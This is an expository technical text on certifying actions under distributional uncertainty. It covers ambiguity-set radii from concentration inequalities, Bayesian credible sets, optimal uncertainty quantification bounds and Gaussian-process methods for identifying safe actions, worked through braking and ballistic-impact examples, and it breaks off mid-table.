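The draws of w must come from the real world, because values that engineers choose in a simulator carry no information about how often each environment occurs.

For 50 environments and δ = 0.05, the radius after 1,000 observations is 5.23. No two distributions are more than 2 apart in L1 distance, so the ambiguity set contains every distribution, and an action passes only if it succeeds in all 50 environments. The radius drops below 2 after about 8,200 observations. The experiments used a radius of 0.15, which takes about 2.1 million observations to reach, but they ran for at most 300 trials.

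Weissman and co-authors proved a much sharper inequality in 2003, which Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate. In a slightly simplified form it says that

P(L1 distance ≥ r) ≤ (2^|Ω| − 2) · e^(−tr²/2)

| Bound, for 50 environments and δ = 0.05 | Radius after 1,000 observations | Observations for a radius of 0.15 |
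|---|---|---|
| Environment by environment, valid at every t | 5.23 | 2,070,000 |
| Environment by environment, valid at one fixed t | 3.08 | 422,000 |
| Weissman and co-authors, valid at every t | 0.32 | 4,900 |
| Weissman and co-authors, valid at one fixed t | 0.27 | 3,350 |

Part of the gap between 2.1 million and 3,350 comes from requiring the radius to hold at every t, which is necessary if an algorithm uses its data to decide when to stop. This requirement multiplies the sample size by about five in the first method and 1.5 in the second. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 126, comes from step 4, which adds up the errors for 50 environments. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each error as if the environment had probability one half, where the standard error is 0.5/√t. But the 50 probabilities sum to one, so most of them must be small, and the frequency of a rare event varies little.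 An environment with probability 0.02 has a standard error of 0.14/√t.

The sharper inequality bounds the whole sum at once. The L1 distance is twice the largest difference between p̂ and p over all *events*, meaning groups of environments. Excluding the empty and complete groups, there are 2^|Ω| − 2 events, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the difference for any given event reaches r/2 is at most e^(−tr²/2). With 50 environments there are about 10¹⁵ events, but this number affects the radius only through its logarithm, which is about 35. The required sample size therefore grows in proportion to |Ω|, compared with roughly |Ω|² for the first method.

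A different argument gives a similar figure. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the expected sum of squared errors is at most 1/t and that changing one observation moves the L1 distance by at most 2/t. Combining these bounds with a standard inequality for functions that no single observation can change much gives about 4,000 observations at one fixed t. Little improvement is possible, because *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) cites a matching lower bound showing that every method needs |Ω|/r² observations in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The proof by Inatsu and colleagues does not seem to require their larger radius, so the smaller one could probably replace it. Even then, their guarantee for the true distribution holds only once the radius is small compared with the slack ξ.

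For the driver, with four road states and δ = 0.05, the sharper inequality gives a radius of 0.75 after 20 days. This lowers the medium setting's worst-case success probability to 0.575. Reducing the radius to 0.10 takes about 1,130 days.

Kullback–Leibler sets need more care, because the divergence in the previous section is infinite when the true distribution gives positive probability to an environment missing from the records. If the reference is the raw frequencies and some environment may not have occurred yet, no finite radius guarantees, at a given confidence level, that the set contains the true distribution. Mardia and colleagues bound the reverse divergence, Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p), which stays finite in that case. With only two outcomes, the probability that this divergence is at least r is at most 2e^(−tr).

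This gives a sensible answer for the driver whose 20 days of records show no ice. For the medium setting, the two outcomes are ice and no ice, and the reverse divergence equals −ln(1 − q), where q is the true probability of ice. With δ = 0.05, the radius is ln(40)/20 ≈ 0.184, so q could be as high as 0.168. The set contains the true value of 0.12 from the earlier example, and the medium setting correctly fails. It would pass after 36 independent days without ice.

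### Continuous environments and the dimension problem

An L1 set around the raw records is useless if w is continuous. The records put all their probability on finitely many points, and a continuous distribution gives those points none, so the L1 distance between the two is always 2, the maximum. If w is discrete but has infinitely many possible values, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* notes that no sample size is enough for every possible distribution. The paper instead offers an error bound that the user computes from the sample.

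The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem, because a record close to the right place counts as nearly right. For a single quantity confined to an interval of length D, the distance is at most D times the largest gap between the recorded and the true cumulative distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality bounds that gap, which gives a radius of

r = D · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

after n records. On a unit interval with δ = 0.05, that is 0.043 for 1,000 records. In the braking example, where the road states span three units and the medium setting needs a radius below 0.05, it takes about 6,640 days.

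In higher dimensions the radius shrinks much more slowly. Suppose that w has d components and is uniformly distributed over a unit cube. To turn n records into this distribution, probability has to travel from the records to every part of the cube. Small cubes of half-width s around the records cover at most n(2s)^d of the volume, so most of the large cube lies further away unless s is large. Averaged over the large cube, the distance to the nearest record is at least

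½ · d/(d+1) · n^(−1/d)

even if somebody places the records as well as possible. With ten components, this is 0.228 for 1,000 records and 0.114 for a million. Halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many records, whereas for a single component four times as many are enough.

Random records do no better than well-placed ones, but for d of three or more they achieve the same rate. If the true distribution has light tails and n is large enough, a valid radius has the form

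r = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n) )^(1/d)

The exponent is 1/2 for one component and, apart from a logarithmic factor, also for two. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown true distribution, so an engineer must assume something about its range or tails to get a number. For example, *Simple bounds for convergence of empirical and occupation measures in 1-Wasserstein distance* (Boissard, 2011) derives finite-sample bounds under a transport-entropy inequality, which rules out heavy tails.

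### Covering only what the decision needs

A set that contains the true distribution protects every decision. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) gives this as its reason for using total variation, which controls the means of all functions with values between 0 and 1 at once. A driver choosing among three speeds needs a much weaker guarantee, since each speed has only one failure region.

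An L1 radius of 0.15 lowers each action's success probability by up to 0.075. For one action fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality justifies subtracting 0.075 at δ = 0.05 after 267 observations. For 50 actions it takes 615, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Neither the number of environments nor the number of components of w affects these figures.

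The bound on an action's success is valid if the set contains the truth, but it can also be valid when the set doesn't. In another of the experiments by Inatsu and colleagues, the reference distribution is given by the frequencies of w recorded so far, and the radius is still 0.15. After 300 draws from 50 environments, these frequencies typically lie about 0.3 from the true ones, so the set almost certainly excludes the truth. Yet for any one action fixed in advance, with g known, the probability that the bound G(x) exceeds the true success probability is at most 3.4 per cent.

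Micheli and colleagues use the same idea to avoid the dimension problem, building on results by Gao. Their method, which applies to expected values, assumes that performance changes by at most L per unit of change in w and subtracts r·L from the average under the reference distribution. If the decision-maker wants only a valid lower bound on the true average for one action, r·L has to exceed the sampling error of that average, which shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. For a performance between 0 and 1 with L = 1, a radius of 0.039 is enough after 1,000 observations, whereas a set that contains a ten-dimensional uniform distribution needs a radius of at least 0.228 with the same number of observations. The method does not carry over directly to a success probability, because success jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and so has no finite L. A bound on the success probability relies on the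 number of actions instead.

With the smaller radius, the guarantee covers only the actions and thresholds that the engineer listed before she saw the data. If she looks at the records and then designs an action that happens to succeed on all of them, the guarantee does not cover that action, whether she has 267 observations or 615. A set that contains the whole distribution still covers it. The smaller radius also makes no allowance for changing conditions, so the engineer has to add any such allowance separately.

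### Bayesian credible sets

The radii above use almost no knowledge of the distribution's shape, so an engineer who knows the shape can do better. In *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals*, Chen, Ma and Ji (2023) assume that the true distribution belongs to a family with a few parameters, such as the normal distributions. They start with a *prior*, a distribution over the parameters that expresses the engineer's initial beliefs, and update it with the records to get the *posterior*. The ambiguity set consists of all members of the family whose parameters lie in a region with posterior probability 1−δ. An action that meets the chance constraint throughout this region also meets it under the true distribution, with posterior probability at least 1−δ.

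For the medium setting, the only parameter that matters is the probability of ice. If the driver starts with a uniform prior and sees one icy day in 20, there is a 95 per cent posterior probability that ice occurs on at most 20.7 per cent of days. A classical exact confidence limit gives 21.6 per cent, so the two approaches nearly agree when the prior is neutral. If her experience of nearby roads instead justifies a prior with a mean of 5 per cent that counts for as much as 20 days of records, the limit drops by almost half, to 11.6 per cent, without any new data. This is still too high for the medium setting.

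For families where the exact region is hard to compute, the paper approximates the posterior by a normal distribution around its peak and takes all parameters within z standard units of the peak, where z is the usual two-sided normal quantile (1.96 for 95 per cent). This radius is correct for a single parameter. With two parameters, such as a mean and a standard deviation, a disc of radius 1.96 holds only about 85 per cent of the probability, and holding 95 per cent requires a radius of 2.45. The radius should therefore increase with the number of parameters.

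The posterior probability also differs in meaning from the confidence level of the earlier bounds. A 95 per cent confidence region contains the truth in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples, whatever the truth is. A 95 per cent credible region usually comes close to that rate when there is plenty of data, but in small samples a confident but mistaken prior can make it miss the truth far more than 5 per cent of the time.

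Chen, Ma and Ji prove that the region shrinks towards the true parameters as independent records accumulate, provided that the prior rules out no parameter value and the family contains the truth. If the family is wrong, the region usually still shrinks, but around the member that fits best. Suppose an engineer fits normal distributions and requires a success probability of 0.999, which puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. If the true distribution is a Student t with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the action fails about 0.5 per cent of the time, five times the allowed rate. More data make the set smaller and the engineer more confident, but do not change the failure rate. If the list of possible environments is finite, she can avoid this risk by using the family of all distributions on the list, but the prior must then cover more parameters and the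 advantage over the counting bounds is smaller.

### When the records are dependent or out of date

All the sample sizes above assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and weather records satisfy neither condition. Icy days come in spells. Suppose whether a day is icy depends only on the day before, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring days. The variance of the recorded frequency is then about nine times as large as with independent days, so 1,130 days give roughly as much information as 125 independent ones. By this rough measure, the driver would need about 10,000 days of records, or 28 years, to match 1,130 independent days.

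Data-driven radii can still be derived under this kind of dependence, but with weaker guarantees. Boissard extends his Wasserstein bounds to contracting Markov chains, in which the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate. Dedecker and Merlevède, in *Behavior of the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and the marginal distributions*, bound the average error for a class of dependent sequences whose distribution stays constant over time. Bobkov and Götze (2010), in *Concentration of empirical distribution functions with applications to non-i.i.d. models*, treat dependent data whose joint distribution satisfies certain technical inequalities. An engineer has to know how strong the dependence is to turn such results into a radius, and a short record gives a poor estimate of that strength. The Bayesian sets also need adjusting for dependence, because the standard posterior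 treats the records as independent.

When road conditions are correlated from one day to the next, even a correct radius covers only the long-run distribution. If 5 per cent of days are icy and the correlation between consecutive days is 0.8, the day after an icy day is icy with probability 0.81. The medium setting then succeeds on 95 per cent of days overall but on only 19 per cent of days that follow an icy one. A driver choosing a setting for tomorrow needs an ambiguity set for tomorrow's distribution given today's road conditions.

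Drift is harder to handle because old records describe a distribution that no longer applies. A confidence radius is still valid only if there is a bound on how fast the distribution drifts. Suppose the distribution of road states moves by at most v per day in L1 distance, and the days are otherwise independent. If the driver uses the last m days, the sharper inequality still bounds the sampling error around the average distribution of those days, and the drift adds at most v(m + 1)/2. A longer window reduces the bound on sampling error but increases the drift term. With v = 0.001, the best window is about 224 days and the total radius is 0.34, so the medium setting fails however long the records go back. A total radius of 0.10 requires drift of no more than about 0.01 *per year* and about 2,500 days of records.

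She cannot prove such a limit from past data, since the drift may speed up. Comparing past winters can show that a limit is already too low, although sampling error makes any two winters look different even if nothing has changed. If she cannot defend any limit on the drift, she has to take the ambiguity set as given, as in the general setting of Micheli and colleagues, and the guarantee is only as good as the judgement of whoever chose the radius.

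## When does a worst-case bound certify an action?

Once the decision-maker has chosen an ambiguity set, the rule G(x) > α either certifies an action or rejects it. The rule may reject an action because it fails too often under every distribution in the set, or under only some of them. To find out which, she also needs the smallest failure probability across the set. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) bases a general theory of certification on both the largest and smallest failure probabilities.

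Their theory also covers cases where the engineer knows the performance function g only in part. It works with an *admissible set* of pairs, each of which combines one possible function g with one possible distribution p of w. A pair belongs to the set if it agrees with everything the engineer knows from physics, experiments and expert judgement. For a fixed action x, the two extreme failure probabilities are

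U = sup p(g(x, w) ≤ h) and L = inf p(g(x, w) ≤ h)

where both run over all admissible pairs. (The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound.) If the true pair is in the set, the true failure probability lies between L and U. When the engineer knows g exactly, U is simply 1 − G(x).

Doubt about g alone can make the two differ. Suppose the driver trusts her road records completely but isn't sure whether the medium setting stops in time on wet roads. Its failure probability is 0.05 if it does, since it then fails only on ice, and 0.15 if it doesn't. So L = 0.05 and U = 0.15, and the allowed 0.10 lies between them.

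### Three verdicts

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| U ≤ 1 − α | certified safe: the action meets the requirement even in the worst admissible case |
| L > 1 − α | shown unsafe: it misses the requirement even in the best admissible case |
| L ≤ 1 − α < U | cannot decide |

An action with U exactly equal to 1 − α passes here but fails the stricter rule G(x) > α. When the allowed failure probability lies strictly between L and U, the action is safe under at least one admissible pair and unsafe under at least one other. Any definite verdict would be wrong under some pair the engineer has not ruled out.

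For the braking example with known g and an L1 set, the failure probability can rise or fall by up to half the radius, which gives these verdicts at an allowed failure probability of 0.10:

| Setting | Failure probability, radius 0.06 | Verdict | Failure probability, radius 0.15 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | safe | 0 | safe |
| Medium | 0.02 to 0.08 | safe | 0 to 0.125 | cannot decide |
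| Fast | 0.12 to 0.18 | unsafe | 0.075 to 0.225 | cannot decide |

At the larger radius, the driver can neither certify the medium setting nor show that the fast one is unsafe. The roads and brakes are the same in both halves of the table, and only her information differs. With 20 days of records, the radius is 0.75, so any setting that fails on even one type of road has a worst-case failure probability of at least 0.375 and can't be certified, however rarely it actually fails. A failed certificate therefore isn't evidence that a setting is dangerous. For a safety requirement, she probably still shouldn't use a setting she can't certify, but she needs more information to decide whether it is safe, and a new design only if it is unsafe.

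### What a mean alone can certify

Owhadi and colleagues introduce the calculation with a quantity Y that lies between 0 and 1 and fails if it reaches a level a. Let Y be the wear on a brake pad, from 0 for a new pad to 1 for one that has worn through. If the workshop knows only this range, U = 1, because every pad might have reached a. Now suppose the workshop also knows the mean wear m, which is below a.

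They picture the probability as a pound of play-dough on a seesaw that balances at m. The task is to put as much dough as possible at a or beyond without tipping the seesaw. Dough to the right of m has the least leverage if it sits exactly at a, and dough to the left has the most leverage at 0. If a share p sits at a and the rest at 0, the balance requires p·a = m, so

U = m/a

This is Markov's inequality, and the argument shows that no smaller bound is valid when only the range and the mean are known. With a = 0.8 and a mean wear of 0.3, up to 37.5 per cent of pads may have failed. But all of them could also have wear of exactly 0.3, in which case none has failed and L = 0. The allowed failure probability of 0.10 lies between these two bounds, so the workshop cannot decide.

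Knowing only the mean, it could certify the pads only if m were 0.08 or less, and could show them unsafe only if m were above 0.82. If it also measures the standard deviation and finds 0.1, the failure level is five standard deviations above the mean. The one-sided Chebyshev bound from the second section then limits the probability of failure to 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8 per cent, so the verdict changes to safe even though the pads are the same.

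### Why a few points are enough

A general theorem explains why the worst cases for the pads and for Chebyshev both put all the probability on two points. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact* (Sun and Liu, 2022) gives Winkler's version. If the engineer's information consists of K *moment constraints*, meaning fixed values for the averages of K functions of w, she only has to search distributions on at most K + 1 points.

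The reason is easiest to see for a distribution on finitely many points:

1. The weights on the points satisfy K + 1 linear equations, one for each moment and one that makes the weights sum to one.
2. If there are more than K + 1 points, there are more weights than equations. The adversary can then shift the weights along some line, in either direction, without breaking any equation.
3. The failure probability is a sum of weights, so along this line it either stays constant or rises in one of the two directions. The adversary moves in a direction that does not lower it until some weight reaches zero, and drops that point.
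4. He repeats this until at most K + 1 points remain. The failure probability has never gone down.

Owhadi and colleagues extend the result to several independent inputs by treating one at a time and holding the others fixed. Each input then needs at most one more point than the number of constraints that involve it, and a constraint that keeps an average within a range counts once. With no constraints, a single point is enough. As Sun and Liu note, the problem then becomes a search for the worst case, which amounts to the older rule that an action must succeed in every environment.

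The theorem reduces a search over all distributions to a search over a short list of numbers, which can still be hard. The failure probability jumps whenever a point crosses the edge of the failure region, and there may be many local maxima. Sun and Liu warn that their numerical method is not guaranteed to reach the global maximum, so they repeat each calculation about 50 times from random starting points. A search that stops short of the global maximum returns a value of U that is too low, which could certify an unsafe action. The dual formulas in the second section err toward values that are too high, which is safer.

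### A steel ball and a steel plate

Owhadi and colleagues' main worked example comes from a test range at the California Institute of Technology, where a gun fires steel balls 1.778 mm across at steel plates. They take the gunner's point of view, so a shot fails if it does not perforate the plate. Three independent inputs vary: the plate is 1.524 to 2.667 mm thick, the ball travels at 2.1 to 2.8 km/s, and it strikes at 0 to 30 degrees from the perpendicular. The distributions of these inputs are unknown, but the mean area of the hole, counting a failed shot as zero, is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². They use a formula fitted to 56 experiments to predict the hole area from the inputs, and they calculate bounds with different amounts of information about that formula.

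Suppose first that the engineer knows only how much each input matters. If one input changes and the other two stay fixed, the hole area can change by at most 8.86 mm² for thickness, 7.20 for speed and 4.17 for angle. *McDiarmid's inequality* bounds how far a function of independent inputs can stray from its mean, using only these three figures. A failed shot lies at least 5.5 mm² below the mean, so the failure probability is at most

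exp( −2 × 5.5² / (8.86² + 7.20² + 4.17²) ) = 66.4 per cent

Owhadi and colleagues then solve the worst-case problem exactly for the same information and get 43.7 per cent. They also find that reducing the uncertainty about the angle would not improve this bound, so their simpler formula for two inputs gives the same value. If the inputs' largest effects are D₁ and D₂, and the shortfall a is between |D₁ − D₂| and D₁ + D₂, the best bound is (D₁ + D₂ − a)²/(4D₁D₂), which is 43.7 per cent for D₁ = 8.86, D₂ = 7.20 and a = 5.5.

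If the engineer also knows the response formula, the bound falls to 37.9 per cent. In the worst case, 62.1 per cent of plates have the minimum thickness and 37.9 per cent the maximum. Every ball arrives head-on at 2.289 km/s, just too slow to perforate the thickest plates. The thin plates get holes of about 8.85 mm², so the mean hole area across all plates is 5.5 mm², the smallest allowed. This worst case has the same form as the one in the pads example, with hole area in place of wear.

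| Information | Upper bound on non-perforation |
|---|---|
| Largest effect of each input, by McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, best possible bound | 43.7% |
| Response formula | 37.9% |
| Response formula, and a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| Response formula, and an angle of exactly 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| Response formula, and uniform distributions for all inputs | 3.8% |

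McDiarmid's figure is a valid upper bound on the failure probability if the assumptions hold, but the same assumptions allow a tighter one. If at most half the shots were allowed to fail, an engineer who relied on McDiarmid's inequality could not certify the gun, and she might pay for new measurements when better mathematics would have been enough. Once she has the best possible bound, only new information or new assumptions can lower it. Knowing the response lowers it from 43.7 to 37.9 per cent, and lowering it to 3.8 per cent requires knowledge of the distributions.

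That last drop depends on assuming a uniform distribution, an easy assumption that nothing in the stated information supports. With an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, it would certify the gun. In *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification*, McKerns, Alexander and colleagues (2019) call their own choice of a uniform distribution "somewhat arbitrary" in a fluid-flow problem. When they replaced it with a truncated normal distribution with the same range and mean, the spread in the predicted position of a shock fell by about a quarter.

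Owhadi and colleagues label the 37.9 per cent bound as the output of an algorithm, because no theorem guarantees that their search found the maximum. A cruder bound needs no search over distributions. The response formula gives a hole area of at most about 9.49 mm² within the stated ranges. For the mean hole area to reach 5.5 mm², at least 5.5/9.49 of the shots must perforate, so at most 42.0 per cent can fail. This bound holds even if the inputs depend on one another, so assuming independence lowers the bound by only about four percentage points here.

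### What to measure next

When the result is "cannot decide", the engineer can look at the worst-case distribution to see what her information fails to rule out. Here it splits the plates between the two extremes of thickness and holds speed and angle constant, which suggests measuring thickness. Owhadi and colleagues choose measurements systematically. They work out how far each possible result of a measurement would narrow the range from L to U, then pick the measurement whose least helpful result narrows it most. Among the means and variances of the three inputs, they select the variance of thickness first and then its mean.

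They also describe a way to test whether a measurement could determine if the action is safe. The engineer calculates one list of results that are possible if the action is safe and another of results that are possible if it is unsafe. A result found only on the first list certifies the action, and one found only on the second shows that it is unsafe. A result on neither list proves that her assumptions are wrong.

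This test depends on the numerical search, which seems to have missed some unsafe cases in their worked example. The measurement is the share of shots at 2.45 km/s or faster. At an allowed failure probability of 10 per cent, they report that this share cannot exceed 0.9 if the gun is unsafe, so a higher result would certify it. Their response formula contradicts this. Suppose every ball travels at 2.5 km/s and strikes at 30 degrees, and 27 per cent of plates have the maximum thickness while the rest have the minimum. The mean hole area is then about 5.6 mm², within the stated range. The measured share is 1, so the test would certify the gun even though 27 per cent of shots fail.

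### More detail about each input

A mean over the whole range gives little information about the tails. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (Jin and Sun, 2025) therefore splits the range of each input into intervals and assumes that the engineer knows each interval's probability, and possibly the mean and mean square within it.

If she knows only the probability of each interval, the bounds are easy to calculate. The intervals divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the probability of a box is the product of its interval probabilities. U is the total probability of the boxes that contain at least one failing point, and L is the total for the boxes in which every point fails. Finer intervals tighten the bounds only near the edge of the failure region, because a box wholly inside or outside the region already contributes equally to U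 and L.

In the largest example, which has ten uncertain inputs, a steel ball hits a magnesium plate. The plate fails if its back face bulges by 0.93 cm or more. Sampling from the true input distributions gives a reference failure probability of 0.0134.

| Information about each of the ten inputs | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 0 | 1 |
| Mean and mean square over the whole range | 0 | 0.0892 |
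| Probabilities of 8 intervals | 0.0003 | 0.0485 |
| Probabilities, means and mean squares in 8 intervals | 0.0131 | 0.0136 |

The last row needs 24 figures for each input, or 240 in total. Jin and Sun calculated them from the true distributions, which they had chosen themselves, so the figures contain no sampling error. An engineer would have to estimate them from data.

The final interval is also narrower than the method can resolve. Its endpoints come from random samples of 50,000 points, with a standard error of about 0.0005, as large as the whole interval. In a five-input example from the same paper, the main results give bounds of 0.2925 and 0.2988 around a reference value of 0.2948, but a separate test with the same information and sample size gives 0.2899 and 0.3031. Both intervals contain the reference value, but a certificate that depended on the third decimal place would not be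 reliable.

Certifying an action is harder when failures are rare. In a roof-truss example with eight inputs, the reference failure probability is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. With detailed information on four of the inputs and only the ranges of the others, U falls to 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ and L stays at 0. That value of U is low enough to certify the roof at one failure in 10,000 but not at one in 100,000, although the reference rate is about one in two million.

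Jin and Sun's method requires every input to have a bounded range and to be independent of the others. The independence assumption matters more as failures become rarer. If a structure fails only when a load and a defect coincide, and each occurs with probability 0.01, the failure probability is 0.0001 if they are independent and 0.01 if they always occur together.

### Combining the two confidence levels

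So far we have assumed that the admissible set contains the truth. Owhadi and colleagues leave information from random samples to later work, calling it a "very delicate topic". When the engineer builds the set from data, it can exclude the truth in two ways. The ambiguity set may exclude the true distribution, with probability at most δ₁. The true g may also lie outside the intervals given by a statistical model, such as the Gaussian process in the next section. Let δ₂ bound the probability that this happens for any action and environment.

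The probability that at least one of these errors occurs is at most the sum of the two, whether or not they are related. If neither occurs, the engineer can count an environment as a success only when the lower end of its interval exceeds h, and take the lowest total probability that any distribution in the set gives to those environments. The true success probability is at least as high. The certificate therefore holds with probability at least

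1 − δ₁ − δ₂

With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed overall confidence is 0.90. The 1 − 2δ in Inatsu and colleagues' theorem is the case where the two allowances are equal. If the two errors are independent, the figure improves only to 0.95², or 0.9025. To reach 0.95 overall, the engineer can set each allowance to 0.025, which often requires little extra data. With 50 environments and an L1 radius of 0.15, the sharper inequality in the previous section then requires about 60 more observations than the original 3,350. But if she chose the radius by judgement, δ₁ cannot be calculated, and she can claim confidence 1 − δ₂ only on the condition that the set contains the true distribution.

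The combined confidence describes the method over many repetitions, including those that end without a certificate. Suppose 100 teams each test one design at a combined confidence of 0.90, and 90 of the designs are unsafe. On average, up to nine unsafe designs may get a certificate. If nine do, and all ten safe designs do too, nearly half of the 19 certificates are wrong. To judge how likely her own certificate is to be right, an engineer therefore also needs a rough idea of what share of designs like hers are safe. Even if her certificate is right, she cannot use α or the combined confidence to predict which uses will fail.

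## How are safe actions identified when the system must be learned from trials?

So far we have assumed that the engineer can look up or calculate whether an action succeeds in each environment. Often she can find out only by testing a prototype or running a long simulation, one combination of x and w at a time. With 50 actions and 50 environments there are 2,500 combinations, and she may be able to run only a few hundred trials. She has to use those to predict the results for the remaining combinations, and her certificate has to allow for errors in the predictions.

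The 2021 method of Inatsu and colleagues identifies actions that meet the requirement G(x) > α. The ambiguity set stays fixed, so the confidence level covers only errors about g, which is the δ₂ of the combined certificate. The method needs the simulator setting, in which the engineer chooses both x and w in every trial.

### Predicting the untested combinations

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Before any trials, it treats the performance at each combination as a normally distributed unknown with mean zero. A *kernel* k gives the covariance between the performances at any two combinations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

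k = σ_f² · exp(−d²/ℓ)

where σ_f² is the prior variance, d is the distance between the two combinations, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. A large ℓ expresses a belief that g is smooth.

After t trials with results y = (y₁, …, y_t) and noise variance s², the updated distribution is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at (x, w) are

μ_t = k_tᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ y

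σ_t² = k((x, w), (x, w)) − k_tᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ k_t

Here k_t contains the covariances between (x, w) and the tested combinations, K_t contains the covariances among the tested combinations, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the results, and the variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the trials.

With one noiseless trial and a prior variance of 1, these formulas reduce to a mean of ρy and a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the tested and untested combinations. If neighbouring road states are one unit apart and ℓ = 4, then ρ ≈ 0.78, and a test on a damp road lowers the standard deviation for a wet road from 1 to 0.63. With ℓ = 1, the same test lowers the standard deviation only to 0.93.

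The formula for the variance does not include the results y, so for a given kernel, the model's uncertainty depends only on where the engineer has tested, even if the results are far from what the model predicted.

### From intervals for g to bounds on G(x)

Inatsu and colleagues turn these predictions into bounds on the worst-case success probability in three steps. The description below initially omits a small margin added for their theorems.

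1. For each combination, take the interval from l = μ_t − bσ_t to u = μ_t + bσ_t, where the multiplier b sets how cautious the interval is. (They write β^½ for b.)
2. Label the combination a success if l > h and a failure if u ≤ h. Otherwise it is undecided, and its success indicator could be 0 or 1.
3. Calculate the worst case over the ambiguity set twice, first counting undecided combinations as failures and then as successes:

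G_low(x) = inf_{p ∈ A} Σ_w 1[l(x, w) > h] · p(w)

G_up(x) = inf_{p ∈ A} Σ_w 1[u(x, w) > h] · p(w)

For an L1 ball, each of these is a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities p(w), plus one variable per environment that bounds the absolute change in its probability. Because the labels are 0 or 1, the earlier L1 formula gives the same answer without a solver.

If every interval for action x contains the true g(x, w), then G(x) lies between G_low(x) and G_up(x). To see this, note that l ≤ g ≤ u implies

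1[l > h] ≤ 1[g > h] ≤ 1[u > h]

in every environment. Multiplying by p(w), which is never negative, and adding up over w keeps this order for every distribution p. The success probability under any p in A is therefore at least Σ_w 1[l > h] · p(w), which is at least G_low(x). Since that holds for every p in A, it holds for the infimum G(x). The same argument with g and u gives G(x) ≤ G_up(x). The proof does not need to know how G(x) itself is distributed, which helps because G(x) does not follow a normal distribution even when g does.

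Suppose that the gap after an emergency stop must exceed 1 metre, and that tests of the medium setting have given these intervals with b = 2:

| Road | Reference probability | Interval for the gap (metres) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.60 | 5.1 to 6.3 | success |
| Damp | 0.25 | 3.0 to 4.4 | success |
| Wet | 0.10 | 0.6 to 2.2 | undecided |
| Icy | 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.7 | failure |

With an L1 radius of 0.06, the adversary can move 0.03 of probability into failing environments. If wet roads count as failures, G_low = 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82. If they count as successes, G_up = 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. The required 0.9 lies between the two, so the driver needs to know more about wet roads. More tests on dry roads could help only if dry-road results are correlated with wet-road results.

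With a radius of 0.15, the values are 0.775 and 0.875. The medium setting then fails the robust requirement even if it always stops in time on wet roads, so it needs no further trials. A wider ambiguity set can therefore reduce the number of trials, but only by rejecting actions that may be safe under the true distribution.

The choice b = 2 keeps the example readable but is too small for a guarantee. The bounds on all actions hold together only if all the intervals do. Inatsu and colleagues ensure this with

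b_t² = 2 ln( |X×Ω| π² t² / (3δ) )

where |X×Ω| is the number of combinations. A normal variable strays more than b standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−b²/2). Adding this up over all combinations and all t gives δ/2, and the other half of δ covers the margin. For 2,500 combinations and δ = 0.05, b is 4.9 at the first trial and 6.8 at the 300th.

Part of that growth is avoidable if the prior is right. A posterior probability then stays valid no matter when the engineer stops, so a certificate that concerns only the final list doesn't need the factor t². Without that factor or the margin, a constant b of about 4.65 gives a confidence of 0.95.

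### Sorting the actions and choosing the next trial

After each trial, the algorithm certifies every action with G_low(x) > α and rejects every action with G_up(x) ≤ α. It stops when every action has been certified or rejected. If all the intervals contain the true values, every certified action is safe, so the engineer can choose any of them afterwards.

To choose the next trial, the algorithm scores each combination by the expected number of undecided actions that a trial there would certify. Inatsu and colleagues adapted this score from MILE, a rule for ordinary level sets by Zanette and co-authors. In the braking example, the predicted gap for the medium setting on a wet road has mean 1.4 metres and standard deviation 0.4. If the test noise has standard deviation 0.2, the measured gap will have mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.45. The test would reduce the model's standard deviation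 to 0.18, and the lower end of the new interval would exceed 1 metre if the measured gap were above about 1.35 metres. One wet-road test therefore has a 55 per cent chance of certifying the medium setting and a 2 per cent chance of rejecting it. Otherwise, the setting remains undecided.

A likely rejection adds nothing to the score, which makes sense if the engineer mainly wants safe actions to choose from. But early on the score is often zero everywhere, because no single trial can settle enough environments to certify an action, so the algorithm needs a second criterion with a small weight γ. One version uses the model's standard deviation, so it tests where the model is most uncertain. The other uses a modified MILE score, which rewards settling individual combinations as successes. When Inatsu and colleagues set γ to zero, the method failed on all four of their benchmark functions.

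Computing the score is slow if done directly. For each of 2,500 possible trials and each undecided action, the program would draw 1,000 random results and calculate a worst case for each. Three lemmas reduce this work:

1. The lower end of each future interval is a linear function of the trial's result. Each environment therefore has one cut-off at which its label changes, and 50 cut-offs divide the possible results into 51 ranges. Within a range all the labels stay the same, so one worst-case calculation per range gives the exact score.
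2. The reference distribution belongs to the ambiguity set. If the success probability under it is no higher than α, the worst case cannot be higher either, and the program can skip the calculation.
3. Most of the 51 ranges are very unlikely to contain the result. Skipping every range with probability below 0.0001 changes the score by at most 0.0051 for each undecided action.

| Method of calculation | Average time per trial on the Booth function (seconds) |
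|---|---|
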